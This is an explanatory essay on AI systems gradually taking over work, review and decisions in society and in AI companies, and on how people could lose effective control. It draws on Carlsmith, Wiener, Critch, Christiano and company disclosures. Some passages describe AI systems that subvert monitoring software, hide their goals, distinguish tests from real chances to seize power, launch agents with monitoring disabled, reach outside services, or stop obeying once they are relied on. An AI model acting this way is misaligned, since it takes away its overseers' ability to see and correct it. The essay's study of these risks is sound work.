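# Handing civilisation over to AI systems and losing track of what they do

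## The scenario and where the worry comes from

People could hand civilisation over to AI systems by letting them run the economy, the state, the police and the courts, mostly by choice and under pressure from competitors who are doing the same. An area has been handed over when AI systems do the work, check it and make the decisions, and people no longer effectively control it. The worry is about losing knowledge as well as power. Once machines do the work, check it and settle the disputes that arise from it, people may no longer be able to follow what is going on in their own society. Writers and scientists have described versions of this for more than a century.

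The philosopher Joe Carlsmith briefly described this scenario in an August 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He imagined people who had intentionally handed off huge portions of their civilisation to AI systems and had "lost their epistemic grip on the world". Epistemic grip is people's ability to understand what is happening in their society, why, and what would change it, well enough to notice and correct errors. Carlsmith expected someone to reply that there would still be laws and norms, but he did not think that was enough. He wanted "a really developed understanding of what's likely to happen in that circumstance" before anyone went ahead.

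The remark was a reply to an objection. Carlsmith had just said that once people have created beings vastly more powerful than themselves, whether they keep power depends on what those beings want. Patel answered that he expects the US government to protect him because of a system of incentives, institutions and norms, and that its "motives" matter little. Carlsmith conceded that one can hope for the same with AI. But people staff the system in Patel's example and can watch it from inside, while in the world Carlsmith went on to describe, machines staff much of that system.

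### Agents, alignment and takeover

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each one. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when a company connects it to email and payment systems and tells it to settle overdue invoices.

Carlsmith is concerned with agents that make plans using a model of the world, rate those plans by some set of criteria, and act on the result. These agents also understand their own situation, including who has power over them. By an AI model's "values" he means the criteria it uses to choose between plans, regardless of how it describes itself. Developers can train a model to output nearly anything, so a fluent account of human morality is weak evidence about how the model will choose. In 2024 he thought that OpenAI's GPT-4 in many cases did not plan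 in this way, but that judgement about one model does not carry over to the agents of late 2026.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people responsible for it intend. Carlsmith told Patel that alignment is difficult partly because developers cannot run the most important test, which would be to let a system seize control of the world, observe that it did so, and then correct it. They have to train it on other situations and hope that what it learns carries over. Patel thought it might carry over quite well, just as a child whose parents teach it not to hit its siblings grows into an adult who does not shoot strangers. Developers could likewise stage mock opportunities to seize power and train the system to decline them.

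According to Carlsmith, whether that works depends on when the training happens. A system that already understands its circumstances, and has some reason to hide what it wants, may be able to tell a mock opportunity from a real one. If it can, its good behaviour in the mock case shows little. Carlsmith granted that a system developers shape early, while it is still unsophisticated, may never come to be at odds with its trainers. He also granted that developers have many tools, and said he was not there to announce "90% doom". But he complained that the work takes serious effort, and that a company in a hurry may prefer to use its computing power on the next, larger model.

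Takeover means AI systems seizing power that people did not give them. The usual reason for expecting it is that power is useful for almost any aim. A system that cares about the world's long-run future may get more of what it wants by taking control than by remaining someone's tool. Carlsmith called this a very specific scenario. If many actors hold power and training has at least partly worked, the system would have to consider its odds of success and how well it could do within the rules, and it is much less obvious that seizing power would be the better choice.

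### From power taken to power given

Carlsmith arranges takeover scenarios along a spectrum, based on how much of civilisation people had deliberately handed to AI systems before the takeover and how much the systems took for themselves.

At one end, people have handed over very little. AI capability rises explosively inside a single project before the wider economy has made much use of it, concentrating an enormous amount of intelligence there. He counts this among the scariest cases, partly because nobody outside has time to react.

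In the middle, people have handed some things over to AI systems, perhaps the military, scientific research, or all of their cybersecurity. Each such rollout amounts, in his words, to "giving the AIs power that they don't have to take". In an earlier interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has thought at length about how a takeover could happen, explained why governments might do this knowingly. No major power wants AI to overthrow every human government, but each fears that a rival with automated industry and automated forces would leave it helpless. A country with a lead of a year or two can hold off on building an army that might one day disobey, but it may take the risk when the race is close.

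Shulman's account also blurs the line between people giving AI systems power and the systems taking it. In his scenario, AI systems have already subverted the software that people use to monitor and train them, so the reports people receive are reassuring. Believing that their systems are under control, governments build and authorise more. The transfer is formally voluntary, but the people making it are wrong about what they are handing power to. The amount of power they "intentionally" gave away would therefore be a poor measure of how much they chose.

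At the far end of the spectrum, AI systems largely run the world because people let them. Competitive pressure may have pushed people into this, but they chose each step. Carlsmith describes a world where a lot happens very fast, police and courts are automated, and people have a hard time understanding what is going on.

He told Patel that he thinks about this last case somewhat less than the others, because it is probably further in the future. He hopes that people will not hand things over as soon as someone builds a capable system, and he noted that societies can be slow to adopt a technology. In general he considers the category "somewhat safer", though he still called it "intense".

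These reasons concern when the scenario might happen and how likely it is. If it is far off, there is time to prepare, and if adoption is slow, people may see trouble in one automated court before other countries copy it. But the situation would be no better for people who end up in it anyway. Slow adoption also gives people time to get used to each step, so gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, could happen without much protest.

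The remark about epistemic grip is also oddly placed. Every case on the spectrum ends in takeover, but the remark applies even without one. If the AI systems never seized anything and meant no harm, people who could not follow events would still be unable to find and correct an ordinary mistake in a benefits system or a court. They would also have trouble telling this situation from a takeover.

### Forster, Wiener and Weizenbaum

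E. M. Forster imagined a version without a takeover in *The Machine Stops* (1909). People live underground, each in a small room, and a worldwide Machine supplies food, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. A Central Committee still announces policy, and in theory the Machine is still a human tool. Its designers left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only a portion. The better a man knew his own duties, the less he knew of his neighbour's, until in all the world "there was not one who understood the monster as a whole".

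The abolition of respirators in the story bears closely on epistemic grip. Respirators once let the inhabitants visit the surface of the earth, but hardly anyone minds when the authorities abolish them. A few lecturers protest that they have lost access to their subject, then find that a lecture on the sea is just as stimulating when they compile it from other lectures. By accepting the change, people give up their last means of checking what they learn from the Machine against anything outside it.

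In the other episode, Vashti, the main character, hears gasping noises in her music and reports them to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair. She threatens to go to the Central Committee and learns that it accepts no personal complaints. The mending committee refuses to tell her whether others have complained. In time she hears the gasp as part of the melody. People also get used to foul bath water and mouldy artificial fruit. Eventually the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and a popular lecturer asks everybody to be patient. Then the communication system fails worldwide, and the inhabitants die in the tunnels outside their rooms.

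E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" shows that people can lose control of a system without it seizing power, though a story is not evidence about what will happen. The Machine polices its inhabitants roughly, but it has no ambition that could be called misaligned. It wears out, and the people who depend on it have lost the ability to notice its faults and the skill to repair them.

Forster put much of this down to comfort and complacency. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), added the speed of machines as a cause that would trouble alert and diligent people too. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines can work too fast for people to intervene in time, even if the machines are no cleverer than their owners. He rejected the common belief that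 people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. He conceded that people may eventually be able to understand anything they build, but they may understand it too late to act, like a driver who learns of a wall only after hitting it.

His working example was checkers. The programs of the time scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move. A learning program also searched the record of earlier games for the weights that best matched winning. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat its programmer. The programmer had chosen the factors but could no longer predict how the program would use them.

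Wiener then argued that to control a machine, people need the information that would prompt them to stop it as well as the ability to do so. Much later discussion depends on this point. He compared the lack of such information to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. A factory owner who sets his plant to maximum output can switch it off at any time, but he may go bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Effective control therefore takes enough information and enough time, along with a workable way to change what the system does. Where people cannot intervene in time, Wiener added, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want, which is an early form of the alignment problem. His darkest illustration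 was a machine that learns to fight from war games and wins on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

Wiener did hedge, as he thought the human brain would for a long time still do better than the machine at some level, even if that level kept rising. Most of his examples also involve one machine and one owner, and he did not work out what happens when very many fast machines deal mainly with each other.

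By 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum believed that Wiener's possibility had become fact. His alarm had begun with ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. In the introduction to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1976), he recalls that his secretary had watched him build the program for months and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists proposed that such a system could one day treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum concluded that people rely on machines they do not understand, and interpret them using the only model they have, their own mind. He argued that if their reliance is to rest on anything better than despair or "blind faith", they must be able to explain to themselves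 what the machines do and even how.

The same book has a chapter on incomprehensible programs. As quoted in a Eurozine essay, Weizenbaum argued that no person or small group understands a large system, because teams assemble it over many years and most of the original programmers have moved on by the time it comes into use. As a result, he thought, nobody can know the rules by which the system reaches its decisions. Nobody dares to change those rules much either, since any large alteration may break the whole system beyond repair, so it can only grow. Ronni Rosenberg's thesis *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), which Weizenbaum supervised, argued that a system's incomprehensibility is strongly related to the need to trust it.

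The programs that worried Weizenbaum were small by later standards. His example in 1987 was Globus, a simulation of the world economy in about ten thousand lines of code. The average phone app of 2013 was around five times as long, according to the Eurozine essay. So people have lived for decades with software that no individual understands, and civilisation has survived. The essay is cautious about this, since a long run without disaster does not prove that an arrangement is harmless. It also describes how engineers cope without anyone having to understand every line. For aircraft flight controls, separate teams write different software for the same job, and a majority of the systems can overrule one that disagrees.

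The essay cites a related point by the novelist Stanisław Lem, who wrote in 1964 that no single person understands all the machinery of industrial society and only society as a whole does. If Lem was right, individual ignorance is normal in modern life, so it cannot by itself be what is wrong with a handover. But the knowledge Lem meant was spread among people, who could question one another and share what they knew, and the teams who write rival flight software are also people. In the world Carlsmith described, AI systems could hold most of that knowledge, write the rival versions and count the votes.

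## When delegation becomes handover

Letting AI systems do the work, check it and make the decisions is a handover only when no person or human institution still has effective control of the area. The machines' share of the work does not settle this, because people can delegate a great deal and stay in charge. A bridge engineer can leave every calculation to software and still choose the design, compare the results with her own rough estimate, and refuse to sign.

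Formal authority is the recognised right to decide. A minister has it over her department whether or not she can use it. Effective control is the practical ability to change what a system does. To have it, the people in charge must be able to learn, in a form they understand, that the system is doing something they would reject. They must learn this while they can still prevent the damage or at least repair it. They must also have a way to halt or redirect the system that they could bring themselves to use. In Norbert Wiener's example, a driver with a working brake lacks effective control because he learns of the wall only by hitting it.

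To correct a fault, a supervisor must learn of it, reach it before it does harm, and have a remedy that works. If she succeeds at each step nine times in ten, she corrects 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 of the faults, or about 73%. If she reaches only one in a hundred of the known faults in time, she corrects at most 1%, however good her information and remedies are.

People often keep formal authority after they have lost effective control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from May 2026, when Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre with a slogan that many Koreans took as mockery of their pro-democracy movement. According to the company's internal investigation, staff had asked a generative AI tool for a rhyming phrase. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval, but some signed without opening the attachments,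 and somebody reportedly added the offending slogan later without submitting it for approval. All seven had a right to object, but those who never opened the file, or who signed before the slogan was added, could not object to something they had not seen. The company still had the authority to dismiss its chief executive, and did so after a mass boycott.

### Tools, takeovers and coups

People who use a tool still check its work and make the decisions. A translator who runs a contract through an AI model and then goes over it line by line is using a tool, even if she changes only a few words. If her agency later replaces her review with a second model that looks for mistakes, it has delegated the checking as well. This is still not a handover as long as the agency hears from unhappy clients and can hire translators again. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate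 Humanity?* that delegation does not by itself disempower people who keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

In a takeover, unlike a handover, nobody gives the power away. People may be equally unable to change anything after either one, so the difference matters mostly beforehand, when they can still choose to hand over less power or none. Carl Shulman's scenario, in which governments trust subverted monitoring software, is a borderline case.

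A few people could also use AI to seize power for themselves. Suppose a president replaces police who might refuse unlawful orders with machines that will obey them. Control of the police has passed from the citizens to the president, so this is a coup, not a handover. The distinction matters because more obedient AI makes a handover less dangerous but a coup easier. A coup can also lead to a handover. If the president cannot follow what his machines are doing, he may lose control of them too and remain president in name only.

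### Four hard cases

Whether people have handed over control to a machine depends on which people one means and over what period. An autopilot flies an airliner for most of a typical journey, but nobody would say the crew has handed the aircraft over, because the pilots choose the route, watch the instruments and can disconnect the autopilot with a button. They usually have minutes to react at cruising height but only seconds during an automatic landing in fog, and close to the ground the button may be no use. The crew may have no effective control of the aircraft for those seconds, but the airline and the regulator still control whether aircraft land this way, since they can study a failure and ground the fleet.

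An independent central bank is a harder case, because elected politicians deliberately give up the power to set interest rates and cannot overrule a rise they dislike. But they still control the bank's goal, since they wrote its mandate and can rewrite it. The bank also publishes its reasons, and people can judge its performance from inflation figures after a year or two. People also staff the bank. If a legislature replaced it with an AI system under the same statute, the formal arrangement would not change. Whether this was a handover would depend on whether outside economists could still tell a bad decision from a good one, and whether enough people still knew how to set rates to take the job back.

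A constitutional monarch keeps formal authority but has almost no real power. No bill becomes law in Britain without royal assent, yet no monarch has refused it since 1708. The monarch has the time and information to judge bills, reading state papers and meeting the prime minister regularly, but one who refused a bill would lose the power to refuse another. Power passed to ministers who answer to voters, which most people consider an improvement. Still, the case shows why a signature shouldn't be treated as evidence of control. A minister who signs every ruling that an AI system drafts, and could not reject one without a crisis, would be in the monarch's position. Counting refusals doesn't establish who has control either, since a veto may go unused because it no longer works or because it is so credible that nobody provokes it.

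A benefits agency might pay several million people through an AI system that its director can legally switch off. The switch works, but the agency has dismissed the clerks who used to calculate the payments, so if she uses it, nobody gets paid on Friday. She will therefore use it only when a fault does more harm than a missed payday. This gives her effective control in a catastrophe, but none over smaller faults, such as one that underpays forty thousand people, unless there is a gentler way to correct the system. As the agency becomes more dependent on the system, it has to tolerate larger faults.

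Chin and colleagues therefore advise organisations to introduce AI in reversible steps and keep a fallback. They cite Klarna, a payments company that reported its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents and had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Klarna sharply slowed its hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Although Klarna had delegated a great deal, it never lost effective control, because it could see the decline and still find people to do the job. After a generation of automation, a company in the same position might not be able to find people with the necessary skills.

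### Control as setting and getting goals

Most writers who worry about losing control to AI mean control over the AI. Chin and colleagues complain that these writers seldom explain what control is. Their own account starts from what people want, and defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and "not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which comes whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, which nobody can reliably win.

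On this account, an "entity", such as a person, company or nation, uses a "system" to reach its goals. The entity must be able to set goals and change them when they fail. The system needs a working control loop, in which it repeatedly senses its surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes. It also needs what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, a range of responses wide enough for the problems it will face. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks this variety, as does one whose thermostat takes the temperature once a year. If parts of the system have their own goals, those goals must fit the goals of the whole.

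Much of this matches the conditions of effective control. Sensing gives people information, frequent sensing gives them time, and a strong enough intervention gives them a workable means. Chin and colleagues add goal-setting. People might have excellent information and a working switch but no longer be able to decide what they want, for instance because a board adopts whatever strategy an AI consultant proposes.

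Chin and colleagues also argue that control always depends on who has it and at what level. A delivery company does not steer its trucks, but it can control whether parcels arrive on time by setting routes and paying bonuses. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep. So people could lose control of many particular systems and keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable supply of food. Chin and colleagues say outright that their framework does not require humans to control AI systems.

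Chin and colleagues' test is more permissive than effective control, though less so than it looks. A shepherd is in control because the flock goes to a different field when he changes his mind. The test requires that people be able to re-set their goals, so the systems serving those goals have to respond when they do. A world whose systems kept feeding everybody but could not take a new instruction would fail both standards.

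The definition is harder to apply to humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues describe humanity as having no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge from billions of people's dealings with each other. It can still act as if it had a control loop. When scientists noticed the ozone layer thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. Chin and colleagues think humanity could lose this capacity through many local delegations, each of them often reasonable. One worry is that mistakes that once varied between decision-makers could start to coincide, since by an estimate they cite, three companies supplied 88% of the business market for access to large language models in late 2025. Another is that AI may shape humanity's goals. They cite a 2023 field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on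 roughly 5,000 users of X, in which switching on the platform's algorithmic feed shifted people's political attitudes, and the shift persisted after a return to the chronological feed.

But if humanity's goals are whatever emerges, it is hard to say when they have stopped being its own. Chin and colleagues compare them with the ideals humanity would choose, which nobody can observe. Their notion of losing control is also so broad that it includes people who miss trains and governments that lose elections, though neither has handed anything over. It is easier to take one area at a time and ask whether a human institution could notice a fault in it early enough and correct it.

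### AI companies and their own research

The clearest current case is the research that AI companies delegate to their own systems. In November 2026, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) surveyed this practice in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models and the monitors that watch them. They use "Handoff" to mean the transfer of AI research to AI agents, which they divide into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. They consider Handoff complete when agents have both the ability and the authority to do all three with no human involved.

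People could lose effective control before that point, while they are still in the loop but approve whatever they are sent. In principle, they could also keep control after leaving the loop, if they could see trouble coming and stop the work. Companies publish nearly all the figures themselves, voluntarily and each using its own measures.

Execution is the part of the work delegated furthest to AI. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude models had written more than 90% of the code it merges into its codebase. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. Agents also generate and filter training data and supply the reward signal for later training. Pistillo and colleagues caution that measures such as the share of code count quantity and have an uncertain relation to research progress. These figures show that machines do most of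 the work, which does not by itself meet the definition of handover.

Anthropic says its offline monitor, which checks agents' activity afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. That implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000, which is 0.00005% to 0.0001% of all transcripts. One reading of OpenAI's disclosures suggests that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding sessions reached a human reviewer.

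These percentages describe dedicated safety review on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, but people also check agents' work in other ways. The Decoder reports that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, so people were evidently reading code. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, every agent action on the platform also passes through an automatic online monitor before it takes effect. In August 2026 that monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 actions. Reviewing a small sample can also be enough if it is well chosen, as when tax offices audit only a few returns.

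The percentage of transcripts that people read is a poor measure of how much they miss. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring this directly by having a company plant known flaws in its agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and count how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airport security similarly tests its screeners by projecting fictitious weapons onto their X-ray images. Nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers at an AI company. The monitors may also be unreliable, since OpenAI's agents have launched other agents with monitoring disabled, and a monitor may share the blind spots of the agents it watches.

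An incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 shows each condition of control at work. An agent in a training run had found a way to reach an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. The company therefore had the information quickly, and its means of stopping the run worked, but late. Pistillo and colleagues fear that a surge of flags would lengthen such delays. They calculate that 5,000 flags could take years to clear at 50 human reviews a week, and the exact figure is 100 weeks. This is only a loose guide to practice, because Anthropic's monitor already raises twenty times as many as those 5,000 flags in a normal week, and automated filtering clears nearly all of them. The backlog would build up only if people had to look at every case, which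 a serious incident might require.

People have given up the least control over decisions. They still set the broad direction of research, and senior staff still decide whether to start a costly training run or release a model, among other go/no-go decisions. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026, but "leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. This is one step below full autonomy on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, which starts at no AI involvement. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages.

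In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues interpret the 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and deployment decisions to agents. The definition of "leads" does not support that, and the body of their report describes humans making those decisions. They do have better evidence that the choice of research direction is starting to shift to agents. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and humans' only meaningful role was to set the direction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

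It is less certain whether the people who make the large decisions really control them. AI agents now help to build, run and summarise the tests those decisions are based on. Pistillo and colleagues cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's point that people with formal authority tend to ratify what their better-informed agents propose. In a recent trial they also cite, each participant's AI agent was secretly assigned an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Anthropic has said it is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones.

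Anthropic denies that the process is complete. It says that Claude does not operate fully autonomously on any measured subset of its AI research, and its *When AI builds itself* says of systems that design their own successors, "We are not there yet". Pistillo and colleagues reply that totals can hide a closed loop, since one line of research may run without people even if people are involved in most work on average. The strength of Anthropic's denial therefore depends on how finely it divided the work it measured.

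How much AI speeds up research is also disputed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 judged that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had also estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity boost it was seeing. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubted this estimate and guessed that overall progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast.

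Later statements have weakened the August finding. In early November METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that its internal AI systems were likely contributing. The same month Anthropic told investors that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Pistillo and colleagues report both statements. Neither shows that AI alone has doubled the overall pace of research. Speed is also indirect evidence about control, because a laboratory could double its pace while people still made every important choice, or hand those choices to AI without speeding up.

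On the public evidence, these companies have delegated most execution and routine monitoring but still make the major decisions, at least formally. This is extensive delegation, but not yet a handover. Pistillo and colleagues expect the companies to delegate the rest too, because each step that people still perform slows the others and rivals are under the same pressure. They report that the companies themselves expect to finish between 2027 and 2028.

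In remarks that Pistillo and colleagues quote, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI might advance so fast that "people can no longer follow what's happening or intervene when needed". That is a fair description of losing effective control, and it came from someone whose company is trying to automate its own research. His warning is about what could happen and is not evidence that it has happened.

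Governments are already worse placed than the companies' managers to oversee AI systems. Most of the decisive evidence was redacted in METR's assessment, which Pistillo and colleagues call the most extensive independent one so far. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its own employees'. These evaluators could supply some of the missing information, but access alone would not let anyone outside the company stop a training run. Two bills introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give federal officials emergency powers over AI.

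## How a society could come to be run by AI systems

The pressures that push AI companies to automate their own research also affect other employers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that if companies, governments and audiences everywhere gave in to these pressures, people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever tried to take it from them. A version of the paper appeared at a leading machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The argument is based on incentives and has no experiment behind it, so its conclusion depends on whether each step holds.

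### Why institutions have needed people

People keep institutions serving them partly through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions have also needed people to run them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit control has mattered at least as much. A factory owner has to offer wages that workers will accept. A government needs enough taxpayers, clerks and soldiers to cooperate. Even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects has a reason to keep most of them fed, trained and willing to work.

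That reason disappears once AI does the work better or more cheaply. The explicit controls may formally remain, but they become much weaker. A strike by people whose labour nobody needs costs the employer nothing, and consumers without wages have less money to spend on the companies they prefer.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, a country whose government is funded by oil or other natural resources instead of taxes on its citizens' work. Such governments have often faced little pressure to represent their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might face just as little. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a lot may depend on how strong a country's institutions are when the new revenue begins.

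The implicit control on culture is that communities have to survive. If a community's beliefs stopped its members from working or raising children, it would shrink, and its beliefs would usually become less common. If machines do the work, a harmful ideology can spread without keeping its followers productive. AI systems may also make most of what people read and watch, recommend it to them, and keep them company.

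Competition then puts those who keep human workers at a disadvantage. An employer who retains staff out of loyalty has higher costs than one who does not, and a government that insists on human officials may worry about falling behind its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues add that once students expect AI to take over an occupation soon, fewer of them train for it and employers have less reason to teach them, so the human alternative can get worse before AI has taken over the work.

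Companies that profit from replacing people can spend part of the profit on lobbying and advertising, and the looser laws and friendlier attitudes that result would help them replace more people. This would make it harder for the state or the culture to protect people from economic losses. A legislature could still tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, and shoppers could insist on human-made goods, but people would then rely more on whichever institution protected them. If the state pays everybody's income, people depend entirely on it remaining responsive to them when it needs them least.

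### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence in this way and still live better than ever. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, because people have lost power compared with AI systems. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably secure even what they need.

Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share of spending that people control falls from nearly all of it to a fifth. People then spend twice as much as before, though they no longer determine most of what the economy produces. But if data centres and factories have bid up the price of land fivefold, a household that puts its doubled income into land can buy only two-fifths as much as before. A falling share of spending can therefore leave people with less of anything whose supply does not grow with the economy, even as their incomes rise.

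The distinction also applies to culture and the state. People might enjoy films and friendships that AI mostly supplies, or end up with beliefs and habits that ruin their health. A state might look after its citizens well while ignoring their opinions, or it might stop looking after them. Kulveit and colleagues liken citizens in the extreme case to cattle on an industrial farm, living inside a system they cannot influence. Many people would probably accept the relative version if somebody offered it, but they would then have given up the means of preventing the absolute one.

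### What such a society would look like

Suppose a city needs new buses. An AI system in the transport department forecasts demand and writes a specification for forty. AI sales agents for several manufacturers bid, and one wins after an afternoon of negotiation. The winning manufacturer orders steel and batteries from firms that AI systems also manage, and an automated bank lends it the money. Another system audits the contract, and another drafts the by-law that raises fares. The mayor reads a one-page summary and signs. The passengers, who live on dividends or a monthly payment from the state, get good buses, but none of them could say why this manufacturer won. If the city needed only twenty-five buses, the mayor could find out only from the system that asked for forty, or from another like it.

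National politics could work in much the same way. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to consult AI systems about which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is".

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story about trade between automated firms. Software companies sell an assistant that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can manage their staff directly, and firms that don't use it this way fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, who receive very generous retirement packages. Together these firms form what Critch calls a "production web", which needs nothing from companies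 outside it.

Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a case against the firms under competition law, because the law focuses on harm to consumers. Even worried board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the firms for basic needs and cannot stop them. The firms then use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

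Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and why. Some countries relax these rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so stricter countries follow or fall behind. People ask their governments to shut the web down, but no government can without fighting a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

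Critch calls this kind of competition a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it continues no matter who performs each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Anyone may lead, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. If the economy works like this, making one company or one AI system safer will not change where the economy ends up.

The retellings are weaker evidence for this than they seem, since Critch chose the ending each time. The story also has a gap. Competition explains why firms remove people from their offices, but a fully automated firm could trade at full speed and still use its profits as its shareholders wish, and shareholders would want to protect the drinking water they need. Something else must therefore go wrong. The firms' objectives may be subtly mistaken, which would fit Critch's description of them as large,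 opaque networks that developers trained to get business results. Or each firm may do what its owners want while the firms together cause damage that no owner wanted, as fishing fleets do when they exhaust a shared stock.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, had explained in *What failure looks like* (2019) how the objectives could go wrong. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. Bob has no such way to test whether voting for Alice would bring about the society he wants. As machine learning improves, systems will get much better at achieving measurable goals, and society will increasingly pursue those goals.

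In Christiano's story, companies still make profits, but increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who want to change the world end up with advisers who persuade them that they have. Laws seem to deal with problems, whether or not they do. For a while people notice these failures and choose better measures of success, but correcting them eventually becomes too complicated, and people automate that too. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really are getting richer.

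Christiano's second worry is that training will produce some systems that seek influence. Behaving well is a good way to gain influence, so these systems would score as highly in training as honest ones. They would stay useful until a war or cyberattack left people unable to recover without them, and then stop cooperating. People could also lose control quietly. A general might give an order and find that the automated army ignores it, even though he is still formally in command. Christiano did not claim to know how common such systems would be. He saw some reason for hope because developers improve their systems gradually and may get them to do roughly the right thing before any is sophisticated enough to deceive.

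On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people could not simply take the work back. If they had delegated it to, say, 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way of getting it done. The AI workers would also be powerful enough to stop them, and nearly all the actors in the world would be AI systems that did not want the change.

A more recent and much more detailed scenario, *A history of the future 2025-2040* (2025), reaches a similar world with AI systems that mostly do what people tell them. By about 2028, most competent organisations have stopped hiring technical staff. Around 2030, people still make the strategic decisions in companies and governments, but each is "riding on a vast wave of AI supercognition", and they delegate more as the systems improve. White-collar work ends over the following decade. National governments survive, and China's Communist Party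 promises that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese.

*A history of the future 2025-2040* ends with a thousand people giving instructions to a thousand AI systems, which obey, but what happens depends less on the instructions than on which patterns of behaviour gain power and spread. The narrator suggests that people might have more effect if they understood their world and it still needed them. In the discussion below the piece, one reader objected that many values are compatible with spreading fast, so competition need not wear them away. The author replied that greater intelligence would make competition tighter and leave less room for anything that slows a system down. The reader answered that preserving one's values would take a negligible share of an AI economy's resources. Neither estimated that share, and the objection would succeed if it is as small as the reader thinks.

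### Would aligned AI prevent it?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, contains a sharper form of this objection. Even if nobody earns a wage, somebody owns the companies, and at present all the owners are people. If AI systems receive no wages, all income goes to the owners. If they are paid, their wages could fall to the cost of running them because it is easy to make more of them, and governments could tax whatever was left at more than half. The people who have the money will also decide which films and ideas sell.

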